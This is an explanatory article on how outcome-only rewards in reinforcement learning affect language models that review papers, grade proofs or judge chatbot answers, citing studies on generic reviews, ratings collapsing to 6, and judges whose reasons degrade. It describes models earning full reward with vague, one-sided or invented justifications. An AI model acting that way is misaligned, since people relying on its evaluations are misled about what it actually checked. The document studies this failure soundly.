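# Generic text from language models trained only to match a score

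## Score-matching rewards and what makes a text generic

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now used to evaluate work as well as to write. The model reads an input, writes an analysis of it and ends with a score or verdict. For example, it may write a peer review of a scientific paper and rate it from 1 to 10, grade a mathematical proof, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. A common way to train such a model is to reward it when its final score is close to the score people gave the same input. The analysis is not rewarded separately. Some researchers report that under this training the analysis becomes so vague and shallow that it would fit almost any input. Others find only that it fails to improve.

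Trainers reward the score because it is the only part of the output they can check easily. ICLR, a large annual machine-learning conference, publishes its reviewers' ratings, and anyone can average them to get a reference score. The text of a review has no comparable standard, since two competent reviewers of the same paper often write about different things. *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports an average overlap of about 35% between the points raised by two ICLR reviewers. *ReviewRL* (Zeng, Tian and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for reviewing machine-learning papers, calls the task "a non-verifiable problem with a partially verifiable outcome", where the outcome is the rating.

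### How reinforcement learning changes the model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over all the texts the model might write for a given input. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example outputs (here, example reviews or gradings). In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes its own texts instead of imitating examples, and the training procedure makes the texts that receive high rewards more likely.

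Much of the work on evaluator models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One round of GRPO works as follows.

1. The policy samples several complete outputs for the same input. Each is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question; *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), a study of mathematics and coding tasks, drew eight.
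2. A reward function assigns each rollout a number, r. If the number depends only on the final answer, score or verdict, it is an outcome reward.
3. The algorithm compares each rollout with its group. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation. The result, A, is the group-relative advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so. It also caps how much credit a change in any one token's probability can earn in a single update.

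Two features of this procedure matter for the quality of the text. First, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026), which proposes a different algorithm, describes this as uniform credit for every step, regardless of its contribution to the outcome. A sharp observation in the third sentence of a review and an empty phrase in the fourth are therefore both made more likely or both made less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that rewards each reasoning step separately, but it requires a second model that can score the steps. Second, advantages depend only on differences in reward within the group. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group.

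A further term limits how far the model may drift. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when the two agree. Trainers keep a frozen copy of the model, usually from the end of supervised fine-tuning, as a reference. The quantity that training then maximizes is

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference).

The subtracted part is the KL penalty, weighted by β. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep-learning theory, explains that the policy can still move toward higher reward, but β sets how much is deducted when it makes likely what the reference model gave low probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the starting model drops out of the objective, and training may erase abilities the model had. *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The penalty measures only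 distance from the reference model, so it discourages changes to that model's bad writing habits as well as its good ones.

### Three rewards for a matching score

A score-matching reward is an outcome reward that grows as the model's score s′ approaches the reference score s. Three forms are common.

Zeng and colleagues use a Gaussian kernel, the familiar bell curve:

R = exp(−(s − s′)² / (2σ²)).

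Here s is the average of the human ratings and σ sets the width of the bell. With σ = 1, a perfect match gives a reward of 1, an error of one point gives 0.61 and an error of two points gives 0.14. A wider bell penalizes errors less, so with σ = 2 an error of two points gives 0.61.

The linear form is R = 1 − |s − s′|. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a model that grades proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, so a grade one step off earns half the full reward. On a longer scale, the error must be scaled down to keep the reward between 0 and 1. *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026), another system for reviewing papers, divides the error by the range of the scale, which is 9 for ratings from 1 to 10.

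| Error in points, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Gaussian reward, σ = 1 | Linear reward, error divided by 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.56 |

The Gaussian reward is much lower for a near miss than for a hit, and almost the same for all large errors. The linear reward falls by the same amount for each additional point of error.

A verdict cannot be partly right, so its reward is binary, 1 if it matches the human label and 0 if it does not. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) and *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) both give this rule as the standard way to train a model that picks the better of two answers, and *R-Align* notes that it ignores the quality of the judgment's text. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a single judge with two forms of reward: 2 or 0 for a choice between two answers, and an amount that falls linearly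 with the error for a numerical score. Under GRPO, it makes no difference whether the reward for a correct verdict is 1 or 2 if the score reward is the only one, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale. The scale does matter once a trainer adds other reward terms.

Trainers commonly add reward terms for format. Shao and colleagues multiply the score reward by a check that the output contains a set phrase and a score in the right place. Fang and colleagues include a completeness reward, split equally among a summary, at least one strength, at least one weakness and an overall score. These checks test only whether the parts of a review are present, so a review made entirely of stock phrases can pass them all.

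### Two reviews, one reward

An invented case shows what follows from these formulas. Suppose that a paper presents a model for predicting wheat yields from satellite images, and that its human reviewers gave it an average rating of 6. Among the rollouts is this one:

> The test set is a random sample of fields, so neighbouring fields with the same soil and weather appear in both the training and test data. The 12% gain over the regression baseline may show only that the model recognizes the district. The authors should hold out whole districts and report the gain again. Rating: 6.

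Another rollout for the same paper reads:

> The paper addresses an important problem and presents its method clearly. The results are promising, but the evaluation is somewhat limited, and additional experiments would strengthen the claims. The authors should also discuss the limitations of their approach in more detail. Rating: 6.

Both ratings have an error of zero, so both reviews earn 1 under the Gaussian and linear forms. If the human average were 7, both would earn 0.61 under the Gaussian form with σ = 1 and 0.89 under the linear form. If the task were to accept or reject the paper and both reviews reached the same verdict, they would also earn the same binary reward. None of these formulas includes the review text, so changing σ or the scale cannot give the two reviews different rewards.

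If the two reviews above are grouped with two more rollouts that rate the paper 7 and 8, the Gaussian rewards are 1, 1, 0.61 and 0.14, with a mean of 0.69. The advantages are +0.88 for each of the two reviews, −0.22 for the rollout that rated the paper 7 and −1.55 for the one that rated it 8. Suppose the rollout that rated it 8 also mentioned the neighbouring fields. Its sentence about them would get an advantage of −1.55, like the rest of its tokens, so this update would push the probability of that sentence down while pushing the probability of "additional experiments would strengthen the claims" up.

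Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, make the same point formally for models that choose between two answers. Rewarding the verdict constrains only how often the verdict is right, so two equally accurate models can receive the same reward while giving very different reasons. This result does not determine whether a model will end up writing generic or careful reviews. A model that looks hard for flaws may also rate papers more accurately, and if so, rewarding accurate scores would make careful reviews more common over many updates.

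### A test for generic text

A text is generic if it would fit many other inputs about as well as the one it was written for. Nobody would notice if the stock review of the wheat paper were attached to a paper on protein folding, whereas the review about neighbouring fields fits almost no other paper. *ActReview* (2026), which trains models to write useful review comments, gives a smaller example. Advice to run "additional experiments" suits any empirical paper. It becomes specific when the reviewer identifies the missing experiment, such as a comparison with a particular rival method or an ablation, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what that part contributed.

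Liang and colleagues ran a version of this test on reviews by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. They counted how many of GPT-4's comments on a paper matched a comment by one of its human reviewers. Then they gave each paper from the Nature family of journals the GPT-4 review of another paper from the same journal and category, and the overlap fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. On ICLR papers, shuffling the reviews reduced it from 39.23% to 3.91%. This is good evidence that a general-purpose model need not write interchangeable reviews, though the experiment did not include score-matching training. However, the result covers only comments that matched a human reviewer's, and well over half of GPT-4's comments had no match when compared with a single human reviewer. Some of those may have been stock advice. The same study found that GPT-4 was about twice as likely as human reviewers to ask for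 experiments on more datasets, while humans were nearly seven times as likely as GPT-4 to ask for further ablations.

Other measurements are less favourable. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) turned reviews into graphs of the concepts they mention and compared the graphs for good and weak papers. Human reviewers' graphs had 50% more nodes for weak papers than for good ones, while those of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, had 5.7% more. A review can therefore mention the right topic, and so pass a shuffling test, while hardly responding to the paper's quality.

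A paraphrase of the abstract would pass the test because it clearly belongs to its paper, but it analyses nothing. Researchers therefore also rate analytical depth, meaning engagement with the input's particular methods, evidence and flaws. Zeng and colleagues have another language model, called a judge model, rate depth from 1 to 5. Their definition of depth mentions methodological rigour and gaps in the logic.

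Three other faults often turn up alongside generic writing, and each can occur without it.

A text can be generic without being false. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, built a deliberately trivial program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Human raters found none of its replies specific but 70% of them sensible, compared with 62% for the chatbot DialoGPT. A text can also be specific and false. Shao and colleagues warn that a proof grader can receive its full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing the flaws. Similarly, if a reviewer model objected to a division by zero in the wheat paper's fourth equation, the objection would be specific but false, because that equation contains no division.

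Generic text can also be long. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) reports that in 5 of 31 cases, one of Meta's open Llama models reviewed a Nature Communications paper with a run of brief, unsupported praise. The longest run was 64 sentences long and included "The study will improve clinical practice." In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) counted references to particular figures, equations, sections and the like in reviews of 1,000 conference papers. Human reviews averaged 532 tokens and 2.26 such references. Reviews by Google's small open model Gemma 3 averaged 898 tokens and 0.74 references, while those by Alibaba's Qwen3.5 were longer still and averaged 4.96. The count is a rough guide to specificity, since it correlates only modestly (0.39 for machine reviews, 0.30 for human ones) with the scores of an evaluator model trained on human annotations.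 But it is enough to show that longer reviews can be either less or more specific than shorter ones.

The last fault is low variety among samples for one input. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) separates this from dependence on the input, which it tracks with mutual information, a measure of how much a text reveals about the input behind it. A model could write eight differently worded reviews of the wheat paper that would all suit the protein paper just as well. *RAGEN-2* calls this template collapse, and a check on variety alone would miss it. Eight reviews that all point out the neighbouring fields in nearly the same words have little variety, but none would fit another paper.

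## Peer-review models rewarded for the right rating

In the ReviewRL paper, which appeared at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2025, Zeng and colleagues report that relying only on a reward for the rating led to "overly generic reviews" without analytical depth or useful suggestions. The formulas alone don't determine whether this will happen. The paper also tests it in an experiment, where the effect is much smaller than that description suggests.

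### Training ReviewRL

ReviewRL first searches for related research. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, generates three questions about the submitted paper's novelty, methods and relation to earlier work. A search program then looks for answers in the arXiv preprint archive. The reviewer model receives those answers with the submission, writes out long reasoning, and produces a review with a rating.

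The reviewer started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general chat model with seven billion parameters. It rated papers badly at first, with a mean squared error of 12.0 on the test papers, equivalent to missing the human average by about 3.5 points. Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned it on reviews of ICLR 2024 papers from DeepReview-13k, a collection that includes a long written chain of reasoning with each review. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 2.8, or about 1.7 points.

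Reinforcement learning followed, for 15 steps over 48 hours. It drew on a pool of nearly 18,000 papers, most of them from ICLR and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, and the model wrote eight reviews for each paper it saw. The algorithm was Reinforce++ rather than GRPO, though a run with GRPO ended with nearly the same rating error (2.63 against 2.59). Half of the reward came from rules and half from a judge model:

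R = 0.5 × R_rule + 0.5 × R_judge.

R_rule combines the Gaussian reward for the rating with a deduction for each missing part of the required format, and it lies between 0 and 1. For R_judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct picks the better of two reviews of the same paper, the new one and a reference. R_judge is 1 if the model picks the new review and 0 if it picks the reference. Some references are model-written summaries of several human reviews, and the others are meta-reviews from DeepReview-13k.

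The judge's half is a quality term, meaning a part of the reward that depends on the written analysis, and it can reverse the order of two reviews. Suppose the human average for the wheat paper is 6, the stock review rates it 6, and the review about neighbouring fields rates it 7. With σ = 1, full weight on the rating and no format errors, the rule-based part gives the stock review 1 and the specific review 0.61. If the specific review then beats its reference and the stock review loses, the specific review gets a total of 0.80 and the stock review gets 0.50. Later systems also reward the text. Fang and colleagues add a term for depth, *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) adds one for similarity to human reviews, and *REM-CTX* (2026) combines several terms with equal weights.

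### The claim and the table

For the test, Zeng and colleagues sampled 472 ICLR 2025 papers so that the average human ratings were spread roughly evenly over the scale. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct graded the reviews from 1 to 5 on seven qualities. They also trained a version with only the rule-based half of the reward to find out what the judge's half contributed.

| Quality, graded from 1 to 5 | Fine-tuning only | Fine-tuning, then rule-based reward | Fine-tuning, then rule-based and judge rewards |
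|---|---|---|---|
| Topic coverage | 4.07 | 4.05 | 4.36 |
| Similarity to a human review | 4.01 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Correctness of claims | 4.18 | 4.17 | 4.52 |
| Absence of invented content | 4.15 | 4.18 | 4.62 |
| Analytical depth | 3.99 | 3.96 | 4.18 |
| Actionable insights | 3.97 | 3.90 | 4.12 |
| Adherence to guidelines | 4.08 | 4.06 | 4.37 |

Under the rule-based reward, the grade for analytical depth fell by 0.03 and the grade for actionable insights by 0.07. No other grade moved by more than 0.03, and one of them rose. So the text did not improve, and at most it became very slightly worse. Zeng and colleagues say much the same in their results section, where they report no significant improvement over fine-tuning and slightly lower actionable insights. They attribute generic text to the reward only in the earlier sentence, in their methods section.

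Even the slight decline may be noise. The paper reports no error bars, repeated training runs or significance test. If the judge gives whole-number grades, 14 of the 472 reviews losing one point each would lower the average by 0.03. If the grades vary from paper to paper with a standard deviation of half a point, the difference between two averages would have a standard error of about 0.03. The drop in depth would then be as large as one expects from chance, and the drop in actionable insights about twice that. A second training run with different random samples might also shift all the numbers. The gap of 0.22 in depth between the two rewards is too large for the choice of papers to explain, but it too is based on only one training run for each reward.

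The table also gives little evidence that the model lacks depth. With the rule-based reward alone, the reviewer's grade was 3.96, higher than those of two published review models, DeepReviewer (3.80) and CycleReviewer (3.00). The remark about generic reviews may refer to other runs, perhaps ones without fine-tuning, but the paper prints no sample reviews that would settle this. Or the reviews may have been generic in a way that the grades miss. Nobody tested whether the reviews would also fit papers they weren't written for, and a judge that reads one review at a time cannot detect the same complaint repeated across many reviews.

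The comparison is also harder to interpret because the paper gives the rating error of the fine-tuned model and of the full ReviewRL, but not of the version with the rule-based reward alone. If that version learned to rate papers much better while its text stayed the same, the experiment would be good evidence that a model can improve its ratings without analysing papers more deeply. If its ratings hardly changed in 15 steps, there would be little reason to expect its text to change either. The full system's rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.63, where 1 means that the two rankings agree completely.

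### The gain from the added judge

Adding the judge to training raised all seven grades, but the judge that gave those grades uses similar criteria. The training judge's criteria include factual accuracy, completeness, specific detail, comparison with existing work and constructiveness. The evaluating judge's include correct claims, topic coverage, depth (defined to include placing the paper among related work) and actionable suggestions. The judges are different models from different companies, which removes one kind of bias. Still, a policy that has learned to score well with one judge will probably score well with another that uses similar criteria, and no human graded these reviews.

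The judge reward helped less with depth than with avoiding invented content. Compared with fine-tuning alone, the full system gained 0.19 on depth and 0.47 on the absence of invented content. Zeng and colleagues note that systems graded highly on one quality tend to be graded highly on all of them, and conclude that good reviewing takes many skills at once. Another possible explanation is that the judge's seven grades mostly reflect a single overall impression. Depth also depended partly on the retrieved papers, since the finished system's depth grade fell from 4.18 to 4.04 when the researchers withheld them.

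Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward differently in *PaperCritic*. Following Zeng and colleagues, they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write reviews that a judge prefers to a human review. They then had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, check each criticism separately. A criticism counted only if its premises were correct and it cast serious doubt on a main claim of the paper. An F1 score out of 100 combined precision, the share of a review's criticisms that counted, with recall, the share of known valid criticisms that the review covered.

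The untrained model scored 11.2. Ryu and colleagues tried four conventional training methods, including the preference reward, and none scored above 23.7. A model rewarded directly for the precision and recall of its criticisms reached 45.1. That comparison favors the last model, because its reward and the test use nearly the same criteria. The other models' low precision, which never exceeded 25%, is harder to dismiss. After training on overall preference, at least three quarters of the criticisms in an average review were still mistaken or too minor to matter.

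### Ratings that settle near 6

The rating can also become generic. When Zeng and colleagues skipped fine-tuning and started reinforcement learning from the general chat model, the model came to rate most papers around 6 regardless of quality. They report this collapse separately from the complaint about generic text, and either problem can occur without the other, since a model could write a detailed critique of every paper and still rate them all 6.

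A middle rating is a safe guess because many human ratings fall there. In the conference data of Żurawicki and colleagues, 28.4% of human ratings were a 6 and 23.8% a 5, while ratings of 1, 2, 9 and 10 together made up less than 3%. The untrained chat model probably did not start at 6. Zeng and colleagues say that such models typically overestimate papers, and Żurawicki and colleagues found that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 gave an 8 more often than humans did, by 33 percentage points. If ReviewRL's starting model also overrated papers, its move to 6 came from training on the reward.

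To counter the collapse, Zeng and colleagues trained on fewer papers with an average rating between 5 and 6 and more with very high or very low averages, so that always answering 6 would earn less reward. This helped somewhat, but the ratings covered the whole scale only when the model was also fine-tuned first. The paper reports no run with fine-tuning but without rebalancing, so it is unclear how much rebalancing adds once the model has learned to imitate reviews.

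Imitation can also narrow the range of ratings. *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) first trained a Llama model on official ICLR reviews, then continued training it on sets with different amounts of machine-written reviews. None of this training rewarded matching a score, yet the models trained on machine-written reviews concentrated their ratings in a narrower range than the model trained on none.

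General-purpose models avoid the ends of the scale even when they haven't been trained to match a rating. For *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to review 300 ICLR 2026 papers. Human reviewers used every rating from 0 to 10, but none of the models gave a 0 or a 10. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. None distinguished the papers chosen for a talk from those accepted only as posters, although the median human rating was 6.5 for the talks and 5.33 for the posters.

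### Generic reviews without a rating reward

To judge whether the reward makes reviews generic, we need to know how generic AI reviews are without it. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* has the most detailed numbers, which come from concept graphs. The study covered 6,495 human reviews of 1,683 ICLR and NeurIPS papers and reviews by five general-purpose models. Each node in a graph is a scientific entity, such as a task, method, metric or material. These are the average counts for ICLR 2025.

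| Entities per review section | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses, human reviewers | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| Weaknesses, GPT-4o | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Strengths, human reviewers | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Strengths, GPT-4o | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |

For weak papers, human reviewers wrote more criticism and less praise, while GPT-4o hardly changed the amount of either. Its criticism of weak papers contained less than a third as many entities as the human criticism, and its praise contained more than twice as many as the human praise. An entity count is a crude measure, since it rises with length and includes some very general terms. The study also left out papers on which reviewers disagreed, used a single prompt design, and found that some models occasionally named more entities than humans did. But none of this easily explains why the amounts of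 praise and criticism from GPT-4o changed so little with the quality of the paper.

*Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) reports the same fault from a direct comparison of reviews. Human reviews usually referred to particular sections, tables, figures or results, while GPT-4o's stayed with higher-level comments and never pointed to a specific piece of related work. Fine-tuning does not reliably fix this. *ActReview* lists generic advice, shallow suggestions and repeated claims among the realistic failures of a model that had so far learned only by imitation.

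Some AI reviewers start from a higher level. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark that grades human and AI reviews by the same standards, found that DeepReview came close to human reviewers in analytical depth. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on data from the same project as DeepReview, so ReviewRL may have had fairly good reviews to imitate before it received any reward. AI reviews of submissions to BMJ medical journals averaged 4.00 for constructiveness, compared with 3.00 for human reviews, in early results presented at the Peer Review Congress.

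Human reviews also fall short in some respects. Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of ICLR papers, 62% of them from human reviewers. GPT-5.4 judged only 27% to be both correct and important, and another 28% to be correct but not a serious threat to any main claim. A model that imitates typical reviews will learn to write many criticisms of the second kind, and a reward for the rating does not directly discourage them.

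### Accurate ratings with thin reviews

In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that a review is useful for its arguments, questions and criticism, and that a correct rating guarantees none of these. In their comparison on 1,000 conference papers, the small model Qwen3-8B came slightly closer to the human ratings than OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2, with average errors of 1.03 and 1.14 points. But GPT-5.2 found 42% of the weaknesses named by the human reviewer it matched best, while Qwen3-8B found only 25%. A detector that looks for predictable wording classified 98% of Qwen3-8B's reviews as machine-written and none of GPT-5.2's. However, the weaknesses Qwen3-8B named were more likely than GPT-5.2's to match a human reviewer's.

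Li and colleagues attribute the good ratings to the narrow spread of human scores. About 70% of the ratings in their test set were a 5 or a 6, so a model can come close to the human score by learning where scores usually fall.

Their data also contain the best counterargument. Models that found more of the weaknesses that human reviewers identified also rated papers more accurately, with a correlation of −0.78 between the share found and the rating error. If accurate rating depends on finding the real flaws, rewarding accurate ratings should encourage models to look for them. However, the correlation depends heavily on two older Llama models that did badly on both measures. Across the other seven general-purpose models, it is only about −0.27.

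In the same data, training also improved two models' ratings much more than their criticism, even though they had whole reviews to imitate. OpenReviewer-8B is a Llama model fine-tuned on reviews. Its average rating error was 0.86 points, compared with 2.51 for the Llama model without that training, but it found only slightly more of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised (19% compared with 16%). CycleReviewer-70B had an average error of 1.29 points and found 20% of the weaknesses, while its Llama counterpart had an error of 2.32 and found 16%.

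A small experiment on instructions gave a similar result. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, sorted human reviews into good and bad by signs of care such as length and citations. They had a model turn each group into reviewing guidelines, then gave these to three other models that rated 1,500 ICLR papers. For two of the three, the guidelines drawn from bad reviews produced slightly more accurate ratings than those from good reviews. All the errors were above 3 points, so neither set of guidelines made the models reliable raters.

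Stronger models can give ratings similar to people's but point out different flaws. For rejected papers and posters, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found no significant difference between human ratings and those of GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. In the written reviews across all 300 papers, the models more often criticized missing comparisons with baseline methods, while human reviewers more often mentioned the amount of computation required.

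## Judge models rewarded only for the right verdict

ReviewRL's grades for text hardly moved under a rule-based reward, so that experiment cannot settle whether such a reward makes writing worse. Judge models, which pick the better of two chatbot answers and give reasons, offer a clearer test. Developers use the judges' verdicts as the reward when training chatbots. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues trained a judge only to reach the right verdict. After training, it gave fewer of the reasons that people had given, and its reasons were more often vague.

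### Counting the human reasons a judge recovers

The study uses HelpSteer3, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert annotators' verdicts and written comments. The comments are hard to compare with a judge model's reasons because they mix several points and sometimes contradict one another. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-5 split the comments on each pair into atomic reasons, each making one point. Their test set has 1,000 pairs, 250 each from general conversation, programming, science and technical subjects, and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average.

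The researchers told GPT-5 to keep only specific problems and drop vague or subjective remarks. For two answers about whether Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized her ministers, it kept the objection that one attributed a remark to Geoffrey Howe without evidence, and dropped the comment that the other was "less subjective". The researchers checked 93 of the resulting lists by hand and found them faithful to the original comments.

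A judge under test lists its own reasons, most important first, and then gives its verdict. The scoring has three steps.

1. Another language model compares each human reason with the judge's reasons and scores the match from 0 to 1. A full match must include the same evidence and conditions. A complaint that an answer is illogical, with no indication of where, scores 0.
2. The procedure pairs human reasons with the judge's reasons, using each at most once, so that the total score is as high as possible. One broad reason therefore cannot count as a match for several human ones.
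3. The total, divided by the number of human reasons, gives the score for that pair of answers. The average over all pairs is the judge's rationale consistency.

Every judge must give the same number of reasons, for example five, so a judge cannot raise its score by writing a longer list.

One test case asked for advertisements for a product called Tips. They had a 100-character limit and had to mention playing your game in advance to relieve stress. The first answer was a set of slogans with hashtags, and the second was three labeled options. The annotators preferred the second answer because the first left out the product's name, used hashtags that don't suit advertisements, and exceeded the limit. However, the second answer never mentioned playing in advance.

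The OpenAI models o3-mini and o3 both chose the second answer. The reasons o3-mini gave included that the answer's heading mentioned the 100-character limit, that its emoji gave it a modern style, and that it separated the options clearly. None of its reasons matched a human one, so it scored 0 out of 4. The heading only claimed that the slogans were short enough, and o3-mini counted this as a merit without checking their lengths. By contrast, o3 pointed out that the first answer broke the limit and never named the product, and that the second left out playing in advance. It missed only the hashtags and scored 3 out of 4.

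Partial matches also earn some credit. In a comparison of two stories, the annotators complained that one story confusingly gave a dragon the name of an existing character, Hinata. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote only that this story "has a Hinata dragon", which earned 0.25. It missed the annotators' other two reasons, so its score was 0.25 divided by 3, or about 8%.

Wang and colleagues tested 19 general-purpose models. Models with more accurate verdicts generally recovered more human reasons, but even the best scored only about 0.4 for recovering reasons. On the same measure, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3, although their verdicts were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training, which these experiments did not test for. The comparison also cannot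 show what causes poor reasons, because the models differ in size, data and training.

### The same model under two rewards

To isolate the effect of the reward, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 14 and 30 billion parameters in two ways. Both used GRPO with eight rollouts per pair, and only the reward differed. The first version earned the usual binary reward for its verdict. The second earned a combined reward:

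R = R_reasons × R_verdict.

R_reasons is the average precision of the judge's list, a measure that search engineers use for ranked results. For each reason that matches a human one, it calculates the share of matches among all reasons up to that point, then adds these shares and divides by the number of human reasons. Suppose the annotators gave four reasons and the judge lists five, of which the first, second and fourth match. The shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, so the score is 2.75/4, or 0.69. If the matches come third, fourth and fifth instead, the score falls to 0.36. The reward therefore favors judges that list matching reasons first. Because the formula multiplies its two parts, a right verdict with no matching reason gets as little reward as a wrong verdict.

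The two versions earned nearly identical verdict rewards during training, but under the verdict-only reward, the score for reasons fell steadily and ended about 24% below that of the other version. The table compares the trained judges with the model before training. The creative-writing test has 207 pairs, with reasons from a different group of annotators.

| | Before training | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
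|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

The verdict-only judge recovered about 16% fewer human reasons than the untrained model on HelpSteer3 and about 30% fewer on creative writing. The prompt asked for reasons that were "specific, clear, and well-directed" and told the judge not to be vague, but this wasn't enough to keep the reasons specific when the reward ignored them.

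### From evidence to praise

Wang and colleagues call this decline rationale degeneration. They sorted reasons into three kinds. An evidence-based reason cites something concrete, such as the exact location of an error. A criterion-based reason applies a standard without locating the problem, for example "the code has a logical error". An example of a generic reason is that one answer "is more detailed". Before training, most reasons were evidence-based. Verdict-only training shifted them toward the other two kinds, while the combined reward raised the evidence-based share to 98.7%.

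The researchers also had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, check each reason for seven faults. One-sided praise rose the most under the verdict-only reward. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could verify against the two answers also became more common. The combined reward brought style-only reasons back to about their original level and nearly eliminated the unverifiable claims.

A judge can praise one answer specifically and correctly without comparing it with the other, as in "The second answer names the product in every slogan." So the jump to 62% mainly shows that the judge stopped comparing answers. The shift away from evidence-based reasons is the better measure of vagueness.

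A programming example shows both changes. A user wanted to stop a Python conversion tool from adding certain import lines. The annotators objected that the first answer recommended a command option that was wrong or did not exist, and that the second didn't mention that its option was undocumented. After verdict-only training, the judge praised the first answer for using the correct option, avoiding unnecessary details, being better organized and anticipating potential pitfalls. It gave none of the annotators' reasons. The judge trained with the combined reward criticized the options in both answers.

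Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of checking. A judge has to count characters to find out whether an advertisement is too long, and it needs knowledge of the tool to find out whether a command works. Layout, tone and apparent detail are easier to assess and often lead to the same verdict. If both methods produce the right verdict about equally often, the reward provides little incentive to keep checking. The researchers also suggest that the judge often chooses a winner first and then praises it.

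This account fits the data, but it is an inference from reading the judge's reasons, not a measurement of how much checking the judge did. The scoring model was told to count only the listed reasons, not any longer analysis behind them. A judge that still checked the answers but no longer reported its findings would therefore get the same low score as one that had stopped checking. The judges' accuracy on new tests helps distinguish these possibilities.

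### Effects on verdicts and on chatbots

The judges with the combined reward were more accurate on two benchmarks, which suggests that their reasons still affected their verdicts. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content without being misled by style, and JudgeBench contains difficult questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code.

| Accuracy in % | Verdict-only reward | Combined reward |
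|---|---|---|
| 14-billion model, RM-Bench | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| 14-billion model, JudgeBench | 70.0 | 79.1 |
| 30-billion model, RM-Bench | 84.9 | 87.1 |
| 30-billion model, JudgeBench | 75.7 | 82.0 |

The larger gains came on JudgeBench, where a judge is less likely to reach the right answer by relying on style. The 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 76.2% to 95.2% on code questions but stayed at 82.1% on mathematics questions. These results suggest that the verdict-only judge had learned to check less, or at least never learned to check as well. The two versions reached the same level of reward in training and performed differently only on unfamiliar material, as would be expected if the verdict-only judge relied more on cues specific to its training data.

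The difference between the judges carried over to chatbots trained with them. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter base model to follow instructions, then trained copies of it for 90 steps with each judge as the source of reward. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, the score rose from 41.1 to 62.0 with the verdict-only judge and to 69.1 with the other. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to requirements that a careless judge overlooks, such as word limits and required elements. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping confidence intervals. Although the verdict-only judge gave poor reasons, training with it still produced about three quarters of the gain in creative writing that the better judge did.

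Rewarding only the reasons did not work either, because the judge then produced verdicts that contradicted them. The paper reports this attempt in a short note without figures. In both cases, the problem appeared in the part of the output that the reward left out.

### Could the metric explain the result?

The combined reward and rationale consistency both count matches with human reasons, and both draw on HelpSteer3. A model trained to produce such matches should score well on a measure that counts them, so the rise from 0.251 to 0.372 is weak evidence that its analysis improved in other respects. On creative writing, where the training data was less directly relevant, the rise was only 0.014.

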